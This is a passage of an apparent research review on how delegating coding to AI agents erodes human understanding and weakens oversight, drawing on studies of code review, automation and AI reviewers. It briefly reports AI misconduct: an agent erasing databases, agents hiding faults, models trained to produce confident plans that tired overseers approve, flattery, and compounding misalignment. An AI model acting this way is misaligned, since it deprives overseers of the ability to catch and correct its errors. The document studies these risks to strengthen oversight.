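How much harm the loop does depends on how well agents repair code. If agents fixed every bug correctly, a team would lose little by not understanding the code they fixed. People who build these agents have doubts about their repairs. Lyu and colleagues asked 80 of them to rate 12 practices, and returning maintenance to AI came last, with about 54% rating it effective. Keeping the specifications and tests and having AI rewrite the program from scratch when necessary did somewhat better, at 67%. These ratings are opinions, and "effective"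 is ambiguous, since a practice can keep a product running without helping anyone understand it.

Nobody has yet followed teams over time to see whether the loop strengthens. Tavantzis and colleagues also suggest that developers who no longer understand their systems may come to depend on AI for decisions they can't evaluate, but say this still needs investigation. A simpler explanation for some of the behaviour is that people hand repairs to agents because it is quicker, whether or not they understand the code. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees may also be unusual. Fifteen of the 20 worked at large technology companies, and people who build coding agents for a living are probably more willing than most to delegate to them.

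### Volume and review in the records

Pull request records provide a check on these accounts because they show how much code teams merged and whether anyone reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output, and pull requests did roughly double. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The study concludes that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers rather than having them review faster.

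The reviewers were probably doing more work than before. At the company's level of AI use in April 2026, there were 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 180. If people reviewed 68% of them, the number reviewed would have risen from 89 to about 122, and the number nobody reviewed from 11 to about 58. This calculation is rough because the two figures may not cover exactly the same months.

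When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have taken some care. After the company adopted its target, these pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of the five agents it covered drew more comments, on average, than those from people. But the agents' pull requests in that study merged faster, perhaps because they were narrower in scope.

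The best evidence against a growing problem is that reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes at the company. A revert cancels an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, while pull requests rose 1.8 times. The company merged about the same proportion of pull requests as before. If developers had been merging large amounts of code that soon failed in obvious ways, reverts should have become a larger share of changes.

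This counts against the idea that quality collapsed, but it is weaker evidence about understanding. To revert a change, someone has to notice a fault and trace it to that change, and a team that understands its code less well will find both harder. Teams using agents may also prefer to patch a faulty change instead of reverting it. The merge rate is even less informative because, as the study acknowledges, the company had changed how it decided what to merge.

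Even if code quality held up, the team's understanding could still have declined. An AI reviewer may catch as many faults as a human reviewer, but no colleague learns from its review. The decline would then become apparent only when someone had to make a difficult change or investigate a failure that the AI could not explain. To detect it, researchers would need to track for several years how long such work takes.

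Open-source projects make their code and reviews public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares activity in 2,135 open-source repositories (collections of code) from 224 organisations involved in AI between two periods, the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, and October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests in the last three months, but the true share must be higher, because many tools leave no trace.

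Human review remained about as common as in 2024 for most of this work. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use, but weighting repositories by their number of active contributors eliminates this difference.

Human reviewers left about 4.0 comments per thousand lines of reviewed code in early 2024. By June 2026, that had fallen to 1.8 for code with no detected AI use and 1.4 for code with detected AI use. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

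Their totals suggest a less dramatic reading of the fall in comments per line, most of which comes from larger pull requests. The average reviewed pull request with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while the comments on each fell only from about 1.45 to 1.10. Pull requests with detected AI use were larger still, at about 770 lines, and received about 1.11 comments each. Reviewers may be saying nearly as much about each change as before, even though each change contains much more for them to understand.

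Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention. Code with fewer mistakes needs fewer comments, and an AI reviewer may have already raised the obvious problems. The line counts include files generated by tools, which reviewers have good reason to skip. A reviewer can also understand a change without commenting on it.

The largest fall in review was among 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but about 20% in June 2026. The decline was smaller among repositories that were active throughout, where the typical rate was around 40%. Bodkin and colleagues did not check what the 42 accounts submitted or whether AI wrote it. Some of it may have been routine updates that hardly need a reviewer. But these accounts produced 15% of the merged pull requests in the last quarter, up from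 about 5%, so a growing share of the code came from the accounts that people reviewed least.

### Inside AI laboratories

The companies that develop the most advanced AI models are the most extreme example, because they use those models to build the next ones. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Fortune (2026), and engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google also put AI's share of their new code at 75% or more.

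An eightfold increase is far larger than those in the open-source projects or at the company that aimed to double its output. If Anthropic's engineers had once read all their code and still read at the same pace, they would now be reading an eighth of it. But Anthropic counts shipped code, which may include a lot that nobody needs to study.

Anthropic's report predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an employee from the report, who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

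In September, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development Claude was doing. As Bodkin and colleagues report them, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, and more than 90% involved at least collaboration with AI. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. That person may understand the work thoroughly or hardly at all, so the 26% measures how much Anthropic delegates, not the share of work that nobody understands.

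Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that he barely looked at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people there had no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's leading model, to read what the first had produced. By roon's estimate, people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, published a scale of AI adoption and placed the company on the third step, moving towards the fourth. On the third step, automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. On the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check on whether people understand the results.

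Bodkin and colleagues selected these remarks by a few people to support their case for comprehension audits. Others at the same companies may still read code closely. A researcher who stops reading code can also still understand the system's design and the experiments well, and that may be what Haldar would call the right layer for her work. Selsam's concern goes beyond code. He wrote that staff increasingly depended on models "even to perceive the world," and that human researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research.

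A gap in understanding may also do more harm in a laboratory than in an ordinary software team. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in the code or experiments behind a model can carry over into the trained model. The company may never detect the flaw, and if it does, it may have to retrain the model to remove it. Nobody can yet explain most of a trained model's behaviour by examining its internal numbers, so much of what people can understand about the model comes from the code, data and experiments that produced it.

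Output may also keep accelerating, because each new model can write more of the code for the next. The simple model above held P constant, but if P rises with each generation of AI while people read at the same pace, the gap grows faster over time. Anthropic's report describes an extreme version of this, in which AI systems design their own successors and only computing power limits the pace. The Decoder quotes the report's warning that rare cases of misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions, could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood."

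People outside a laboratory don't know how large its gap already is, because none of the leading companies publishes a measure of what its staff understand. OpenAI and Anthropic report how often people intervene in their agents' work, which Bodkin and colleagues consider the closest substitute. But a researcher may intervene because she has found the mistake in the code, or only because the result looked wrong and she wants the agent to try again.

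## How missing understanding weakens oversight

People who supervise coding agents watch a machine do the routine work and take over if it fails, as plant operators and pilots have done for decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that people in this position are least prepared to help when they are most needed.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest includes rare failures that nobody foresaw, which are harder to handle than anything in an ordinary shift. But the machine now runs the ordinary shifts, so the operator gets little practice.

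### What operators lose

An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that such skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching the plant run may handle it like a beginner. He may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own corrections.

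Operators also lose knowledge of the plants they run. Bainbridge argued that people easily recall only what they use often, and that they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Those taught only in a classroom will probably not understand or remember much. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have the same knowledge. Losing knowledge of the plant is closer to cognitive debt than to deskilling, which is the loss of manual skill.

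Taking over also requires knowing what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has much less information to act on.

Sustained monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Operators were traditionally made to keep a log so that they would stay attentive, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Developers who click through an agent's permission requests may likewise not notice what they are approving.

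Even an attentive operator may be unable to tell whether a computer's decisions are correct. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the operator can't repeat the calculations in time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, for example, a controller can keep the level steady by pumping in more liquid, and the operator sees nothing unusual until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also suggested that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene.

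Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and she did not test the argument as a whole. In Kessel and Wickens's experiment, people who had controlled a system by hand later monitored it better, which supports one part of her argument.

### Out of the loop

People have difficulty taking over from a machine they have only been watching, which later researchers called the "out-of-the-loop performance problem." In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and studied what happened when it failed. Lower situation awareness, meaning a weaker grasp of what was going on and what it implied, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely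 cause was that people had shifted from actively working things out to passively taking in information.

If the same applies to coding agents, a developer who drafts the plan herself should be better able to step in than one who approves a finished plan. However, the experiment was about losing track of a situation, not forgetting over several months how a system works.

People may also monitor a machine less closely when it has been reliable, a tendency known as complacency. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) cites research on this by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for the paper described checking the AI's work at first, but said that "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

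Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for information oneself. Shaw and Nave's participants may have shown it when they adopted a chatbot's wrong answers.

Complacency and automation bias are different from cognitive debt. A developer who understands a payroll program may still approve a bad change because the last fifty were good. A colleague may read every line carefully and miss the same fault because he doesn't know the tax rule it breaks. A reminder to check might help the developer, but her colleague needs to learn the rule. The problems probably also make each other worse, because people have less reason to check code they can't follow.

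### How supervising an agent differs from running a plant

A plant operator and a software developer both need to know the current state of the system they supervise, but this may be harder for a developer who works with an AI agent. An automatic controller leaves a plant's pipes and valves in place, whereas an agent changes the code itself, so a developer who last read it a month ago may have to repair a program that now works differently.

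Agents can also hide faults. If a payment sometimes fails, an agent might make the program retry until the payment goes through. The error message disappears, but the cause of the failure remains, and some customers may pay twice.

The two jobs differ most in how much time people have. A reactor operator may have seconds to respond, while a developer can usually restore the previous version of the program and spend a day finding the cause. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so her argument about taking over applies less strongly to most programming.

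Extra time helps only if someone notices the fault before the agent does something irreversible. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) mentions an agent made by the software company Replit that erased databases. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an international scientific assessment which found that agent failures are distinctively risky because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. An agent that sends payments or deletes files is therefore more like an automated plant than an agent that only proposes code is.

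The research on attention applies less directly, because Bainbridge's operators had too little happening, while a developer usually has too much to read.

A developer may also have a harder time than a plant operator knowing what counts as correct. A plant's display can show target temperatures and pressures next to the current readings. No gauge shows whether a program handles refunds correctly, so someone has to know what the program should do with them.

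### Missing silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people notice such faults. They asked 36 people aged 19 to 35, who all knew at least basic Python, to build six small functions of the kind a gym might use to manage its classes and bills. Participants worked with a coding agent that edited the file directly. They could also read and change the code themselves, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass a set of hidden checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

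The researchers controlled whether the agent's first version was faulty and whether the checks revealed it.

| Condition | Agent's code | Checks | How to find the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Passed | None to find |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Passed | Read the code, reason about the requirements or run a suitable test |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Failed | Read the comment that came with the failed checks |

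In the first round, participants did one task under each of three conditions. They then saw how their solutions had turned out and did three more tasks. The order of the tasks and conditions varied between participants.

Participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 misses, they still rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they did not, so a manager who asked how sure they were would have learned very little about whether they had fixed a defect.

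Time spent on a task better distinguished caught defects from missed ones. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of that difference must come from the time spent repairing defects after finding them. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they caught. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may make a person feel more thorough.

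The billing task shows why ordinary checking often fails. The function had to calculate what each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's version treated refunds like cancelled charges and ignored them. The invented amounts below show what different tests would reveal.

| Entries for one member | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
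|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $30 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

The first two cases are sensible tests, but only the third reveals the defect. A person would think to try it only if she realised that the program could confuse refunds with cancellations, and she would recognise the result as wrong only if she knew that the total should be zero. She could also find the mistake by reading the code, if she knew what it should do with a refund.

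Nine of 12 people solved the easiest of the six tasks. The hardest involved merging overlapping classes in the same room, but the agent's version also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten. Only one of 12 people caught the error, yet their average confidence was still 4.08 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues used people's messages to the agent, tests and edits to trace what they did on each silent-defect task. The 43 unsuccessful attempts ended at different points.

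| Where the attempt ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Most participants therefore checked the code, but they usually lacked a specific idea of how it might be wrong. Some asked the agent to check its own code or handle "edge cases" (unusual inputs) without saying which ones. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example didn't show whether capital letters mattered, tested this, and saw the code fail.

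Programming knowledge seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that people who often delegate work to agents had not become better at checking it.

Participants also improved, catching 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised defects more often. One said that an unexpected failure in the first round had made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have contributed.

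A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits complacency, because a single success might have restored their trust.

The evidence for this is thin, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the two groups mostly faced different tasks. Fading alertness also can't explain the whole drop. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round resolved 39% of silent defects, so if the alertness had worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. It fell to 9%, which suggests that chance or harder tasks played a part.

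The experiment tested attention and evaluation within one session and did not measure cognitive debt that builds up over months. Each function was new to everyone and short enough to read in full, and participants could reopen its written list of requirements at any time, so they could have filled any gap in their understanding within minutes. Devising the right test is probably harder for an old payroll program, where the relevant requirement may be missing from the documents or known only to someone who has left.

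Participants may also have done worse than they would at work because nothing serious depended on the code, and one admitted to making less effort for that reason. But two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a developer has with a reliable agent. Dissanayake and colleagues also did not ask anyone to check a coworker's code, so we can't tell from their results how many of these defects people would have missed if a person had written them.

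### How developers check agents at work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 professional developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and planned the work with it. They also divided large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and contradict that decision hours later in another.

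Few of the developers watched the agent work. Those who did mostly glanced at its reasoning or noticed that it was taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers watched so little partly because the tasks were small and quick, so they could wait for the result. Watching may be more useful when an agent runs for hours.

Developers talked most about reviewing the result. One who wanted to make a tiny change, such as a different font size, spent quite a while working out the code because someone else had, in effect, written it. An agent that fixes one problem may also change other parts of the program, so a careful reviewer has to read everything again after each correction.

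The developers had shortened this work in several ways. Some judged the result by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passed tests as evidence that the code was correct, or skimmed function names and the agent's summary for anything odd. Each of these shortcuts could miss the billing defect. The plan could correctly include subtracting refunds from the total, the tests might not include a refund, and a function that ignores refunds can have a sensible name.

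Developers also tended to trust the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit." Another said they usually have to trust the model when it uses a library they don't know. A lack of understanding weakens oversight directly in these cases, because people rely more on the agent when its mistakes are harder for them to catch.

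Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. The shortcuts are reasonable for low-stakes work. One developer, for example, was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design did not matter. Another read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's account of how it worked. Both matched their effort to the stakes, but a developer who doesn't understand a system may misjudge which changes are low-stakes.

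The interviews show what developers say they do, but not how many faults they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did all three researchers. The agents in the study were more than a year older than those available in autumn 2026, so developers may now delegate larger tasks and read less of the result.

### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents leave their users out of practice, and that developers also build and deploy these agents in ways that actively damage people's ability to oversee them.

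When a person uses an agent, it keeps interrupting her work to ask permission. To judge each request properly, she would need to keep track of the plan, the tools the agent has used, its exchanges with other components and the likely consequences of the next step. This information arrives faster than she can read it, and current tools do little to help her organise it. She gets tired and begins to approve requests without paying close attention.

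Mitchell and colleagues then argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, this habit weakens her judgement and her knowledge of the subject because she looks for evidence and works through problems less often, which leaves her less prepared for the next decision.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. AI companies often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals may produce more such plans, even if no company intends it, and people will examine them even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not report a case of an agent developing this way, but they cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that flattered them.

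Mitchell and colleagues' claim about lasting damage goes further than the evidence. It relies partly on users' own accounts and partly on brain recordings from the essay-writing study, whose analysis had serious problems. Research on doctors has not established that AI causes deskilling either. Mitchell and colleagues' slogan also combines two activities that may have opposite effects. Clicking "approve" all day may well weaken a developer's judgement, but Qiao and colleagues' small study suggests that tracing how an agent's code works can build understanding.

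Their criticism of how agents work would still hold without lasting damage to people's skills. If an agent asks for permission so often that people stop reading the requests, oversight has already failed. If skills were intact, the problem would be easier to fix, since better-timed requests could help immediately.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants got better at catching defects after one round of feedback, which suggests that people can adapt, but those with more experience of agents did no better than the rest. Perhaps people adapt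 only if they find out what they missed, which rarely happens when defects are silent.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that clearer explanations and fuller records, which others expect to solve the problem, would help. But they point out that users seldom study explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or can make people trust a bad decision. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study liked having access to the agent's reasoning but did not read it through.

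### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system.

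These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

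Article 14 rightly treats understanding as part of oversight. A recruiter can stop a ranking system without knowing much about it, but she needs to know what the job requires and which kinds of applicant the system tends to rank incorrectly to notice that it has wrongly put a good applicant near the bottom.

The article also assumes that people can acquire this understanding and keep it. This may be realistic for a system that does one narrow task, but it is harder for general-purpose agents, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as having unreliable abilities that nobody programmed. Keeping the understanding may be difficult even with a narrow system. If Bainbridge is right that people retain such knowledge by using it, a recruiter who attends a training day and then accepts rankings for two years may no longer have it when she needs it. Article 14 sets no minimum level of understanding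 and no test for it, such as the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such rules for listing what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

Making people aware of automation bias may also achieve less than the article's wording suggests. Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but the participants still missed most of the silent defects. They did better after seeing which of their own solutions had failed. Employers might therefore achieve more by showing recruiters examples of past mistakes than by giving them general warnings.

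Most developers who use coding agents fall outside Article 14, because an agent that writes ordinary software is not usually a high-risk system. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the article when they discuss the skills developers now need, but it would apply to most of their work only indirectly. If a company has an agent write a program that ranks job applicants, the article concerns the people who oversee the rankings. The company still has to tell those people about the program's limitations, which it may not know if nobody on its staff understands the code.

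## Whether oversight can do without detailed understanding

Some teams have stopped reading the code their agents write, and their defenders argue that good oversight doesn't require it. The opposing argument, that oversight depends on detailed understanding, has five premises:

1. Overseers must catch faults that nothing signals.
2. To catch such a fault, they need a standard of correctness that does not come from the output itself, and enough knowledge to devise a check that reveals the fault.
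3. That knowledge comes from a mental model of the system.
4. Delegating work to an AI erodes the mental model.
5. Nothing else supplies what the mental model supplied.

If all five hold, a team that delegates its programming will gradually lose the ability to oversee it.

### How well the premises hold

Whether overseers must catch silent defects depends on how much harm the defects do before someone notices. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs from the histories of popular open-source projects. Reviewers had caught about half of them before the code was merged, and the rest came to light only afterwards. Waiting for complaints can be a reasonable form of oversight for a program that plays videos, since the developers can release a fix the next day. It works poorly for a program that sends money or deletes records, because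 the harm is done before anyone complains.

The need for an independent standard is harder to dispute. *The Specification as Quality Gate (2026)* argues that an AI reviewer without a specification can only check code against itself. Yang and colleagues saw this happen with a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A condition in the code did not do what a code comment and the description of the change said it should, but every model approved it. Some standards apply to any program, though, and a tester needs no special knowledge to tell that a program should not crash.

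The third premise is only partly true, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the program's purpose. In Dissanayake and colleagues' gym-billing task, an accountant who had never seen the code could have entered a refund and known what the total should be. But without a mental model of the program, she would have had no particular reason to suspect refunds and might have had to try many other cases first. Such a model matters more in large company systems. In the two industrial codebases that Yang and colleagues studied, only 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowing the project, looking at other files or running the program.

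The premise that delegating to AI erodes understanding fits people who stop looking at the code better than it fits everyone who delegates. In the experiments on small programs, people who used AI generally understood their code less well, but two experiments with larger programs found no clear gap. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a stronger effect in his own projects, where he had agents add entire features and did not review the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in the projects and could no longer decide confidently what to do next.

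Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, since people have proposed several substitutes for a detailed mental model.

### Compilers and managers

Programmers don't read the machine instructions that their compilers produce, and Haldar thinks they can already treat some agent-written code the same way. A team would keep the specification and have the agent regenerate the code from it when necessary, just as it would recompile a program after losing the compiled version. Each earlier move to a higher level of abstraction also alarmed programmers at the time.

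The comparison with compilers fails where the instructions are incomplete. A programming language has a fixed definition, so source code settles nearly everything the compiled program must do, but a prompt leaves more open. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues observed that people often don't say what they mean, and language models fill the gaps with assumptions. For example, "Text patients a reminder the day before" doesn't specify how to handle a mother with two children. An agent has to decide, and it may decide differently if it writes the program again next month.

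If the specification defines every behaviour that matters and the tool follows it reliably, a team can ignore generated code as it ignores compiled code, but people still have to understand the specification.

Managers seem to offer a better precedent, because they give incomplete instructions all the time. A hospital director can run a surgical department well without being able to perform surgery. Software development is moving the same way, according to Dan Shapiro's scale of AI adoption (summarised in Willison, 2026). At one step, the developer reviews AI-written code full-time. At the next, she is more like an engineering manager, working on specifications and plans while agents do the rest.

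A hospital director doesn't need to understand surgery because the surgeons do. She can question them, compare their results over several years, and rely on nurses and other surgeons to tell her if something is wrong. A head of engineering is in a similar position if her developers understand the code. If the developers also become managers of AI agents, nobody will understand the code the way surgeons understand surgery.

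Managers can also judge work by its results, without relying on anyone's explanation. This works if the results are frequent, easy to measure and hard to fake, and if the organisation can survive the failures it learns from. A delivery company can judge its route-planning software by how many parcels arrive on time. A company would learn much less from a fraud-detection system that reported no fraud in its first two years, because missed fraud and an absence of fraud look the same.

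### Tests and specifications

Tests check what a program does, which someone reading its code has to infer. Roychoudhury and colleagues summarise round tables whose participants considered manual review an unreliable safeguard and expected machine-checkable specifications to become the main basis for trust. Agents can draft these specifications from documents, existing code and problem reports.

For some tasks, verifying a program against a specification removes any need to read the code. A program that sorts a list must return the same items in the right order, and any program that always does this is correct. A large shop's refund policy is much harder to state completely. The round tables therefore left it to people to judge whether a specification captures what the users want. Roychoudhury and colleagues also warn that a specification can stop matching the code as the code changes.

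Checks can also confirm that several records agree when all of them are wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a program that traces every number in a scientific report to its source. The program flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results files or run logs, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and run log all contained the same false result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. The same problem arises if an agent writes both the code and its tests, because the same misunderstanding can easily appear in both.

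Tests can replace reading the code if someone who understands what the code is for has examined them, they cover the failures that matter, and the agent cannot change them to make its code pass. A person then has much less to understand. An accountant, for example, can judge whether a list of billing cases is complete without learning to program.

### Explanations on demand

Even if a developer needs to understand the code, she may not need to do so in advance, because an agent can explain any part of a program within a minute. This is a good argument when something has visibly failed and she knows what to ask, but it is weaker for silent defects, which give her no reason to ask.

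The explanation may also be wrong. One of Tavantzis and colleagues' sources considers generated explanations a useful starting point, but "not a substitute for the team deciding what it believes." Studies of other kinds of checking suggest that the form of help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. An AI alone did this correctly 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people took over the cases in which the AI was least confident, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the search results and quotations it had found.

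People who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. Those who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, but the evidence stopped helping as they gained practice. The study didn't involve code review, but it suggests that asking an AI for evidence is more useful than asking for a verdict. For example, if an agent shows a developer a particular refund and the bill it produces, she can judge whether the bill is right. She can't do that if the agent only tells her that the billing function handles refunds correctly.

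A broader study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It tested online participants on factual questions, long documents, attempts at deception and other problems. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. On the items where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy was 28.4% without help and 38.3% after they saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. The improvement came mostly from items where the AI had suggested the right answer, and there was no significant gain on the others.

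By contrast, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments (2026)* found that people caught most of an AI's mistakes and gained more accuracy from its good advice than they lost by following its bad advice. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. The reviewers judged each legal requirement separately, so they had a standard that did not come from the AI, which may be why they did better than Xu and colleagues' participants. A developer who knows what a program should do similarly has her own standard when she asks an agent to explain it.

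### AI reviewers and their blind spots

If people are poor at finding silent defects, perhaps another AI should look for them. Yang and colleagues' results strongly support this. They gave AI reviewers 1,000 changes from open-source projects without telling them that each contained a bug, which people had later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, included the bug among its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from early 2026. A review with Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars.

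Yang and colleagues built the test from equal numbers of bugs that people had caught before the merge and after it, so the 50% catch rate the paper reports for human reviewers is a result of that choice. The AI found 79.6% of the earlier bugs and 64.2% of the later ones. Together, people and the AI would have caught 82.1%, if people reviewed just as carefully when they also had the AI's help. The test contains no bugs that everyone missed, and it does not measure how many of the AI's other comments were false alarms.

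The models' detection rate fell by up to 25.5% on the industrial code. Even in the open-source projects, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most of the bugs they missed were in files they had opened. In one case, Opus 5 cited the faulty line as the standard for judging the rest of the file.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* examines silent defects more directly. Dong had one AI write short Python functions and kept 110 that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. An AI auditor from another company flagged 10.7% of these in a single reading. Over eight readings, it flagged 30% at least once, but also 16% of the correct functions. Pooling 20 readings by three groups of auditors caught 48% of the defective functions but also flagged 36% of the correct ones, so a team using this method to catch half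 the defects would have to investigate many false alarms.

Those three groups never flagged 57 of the faulty functions. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written task did not specify what the function should do in the case the hidden tests covered. The result is tentative because Dong added the rating afterwards and one of the raters was the agent that had run the study. If it is right, reading the code more carefully would not have helped much, because the auditor needed to know what the author of the tests wanted.

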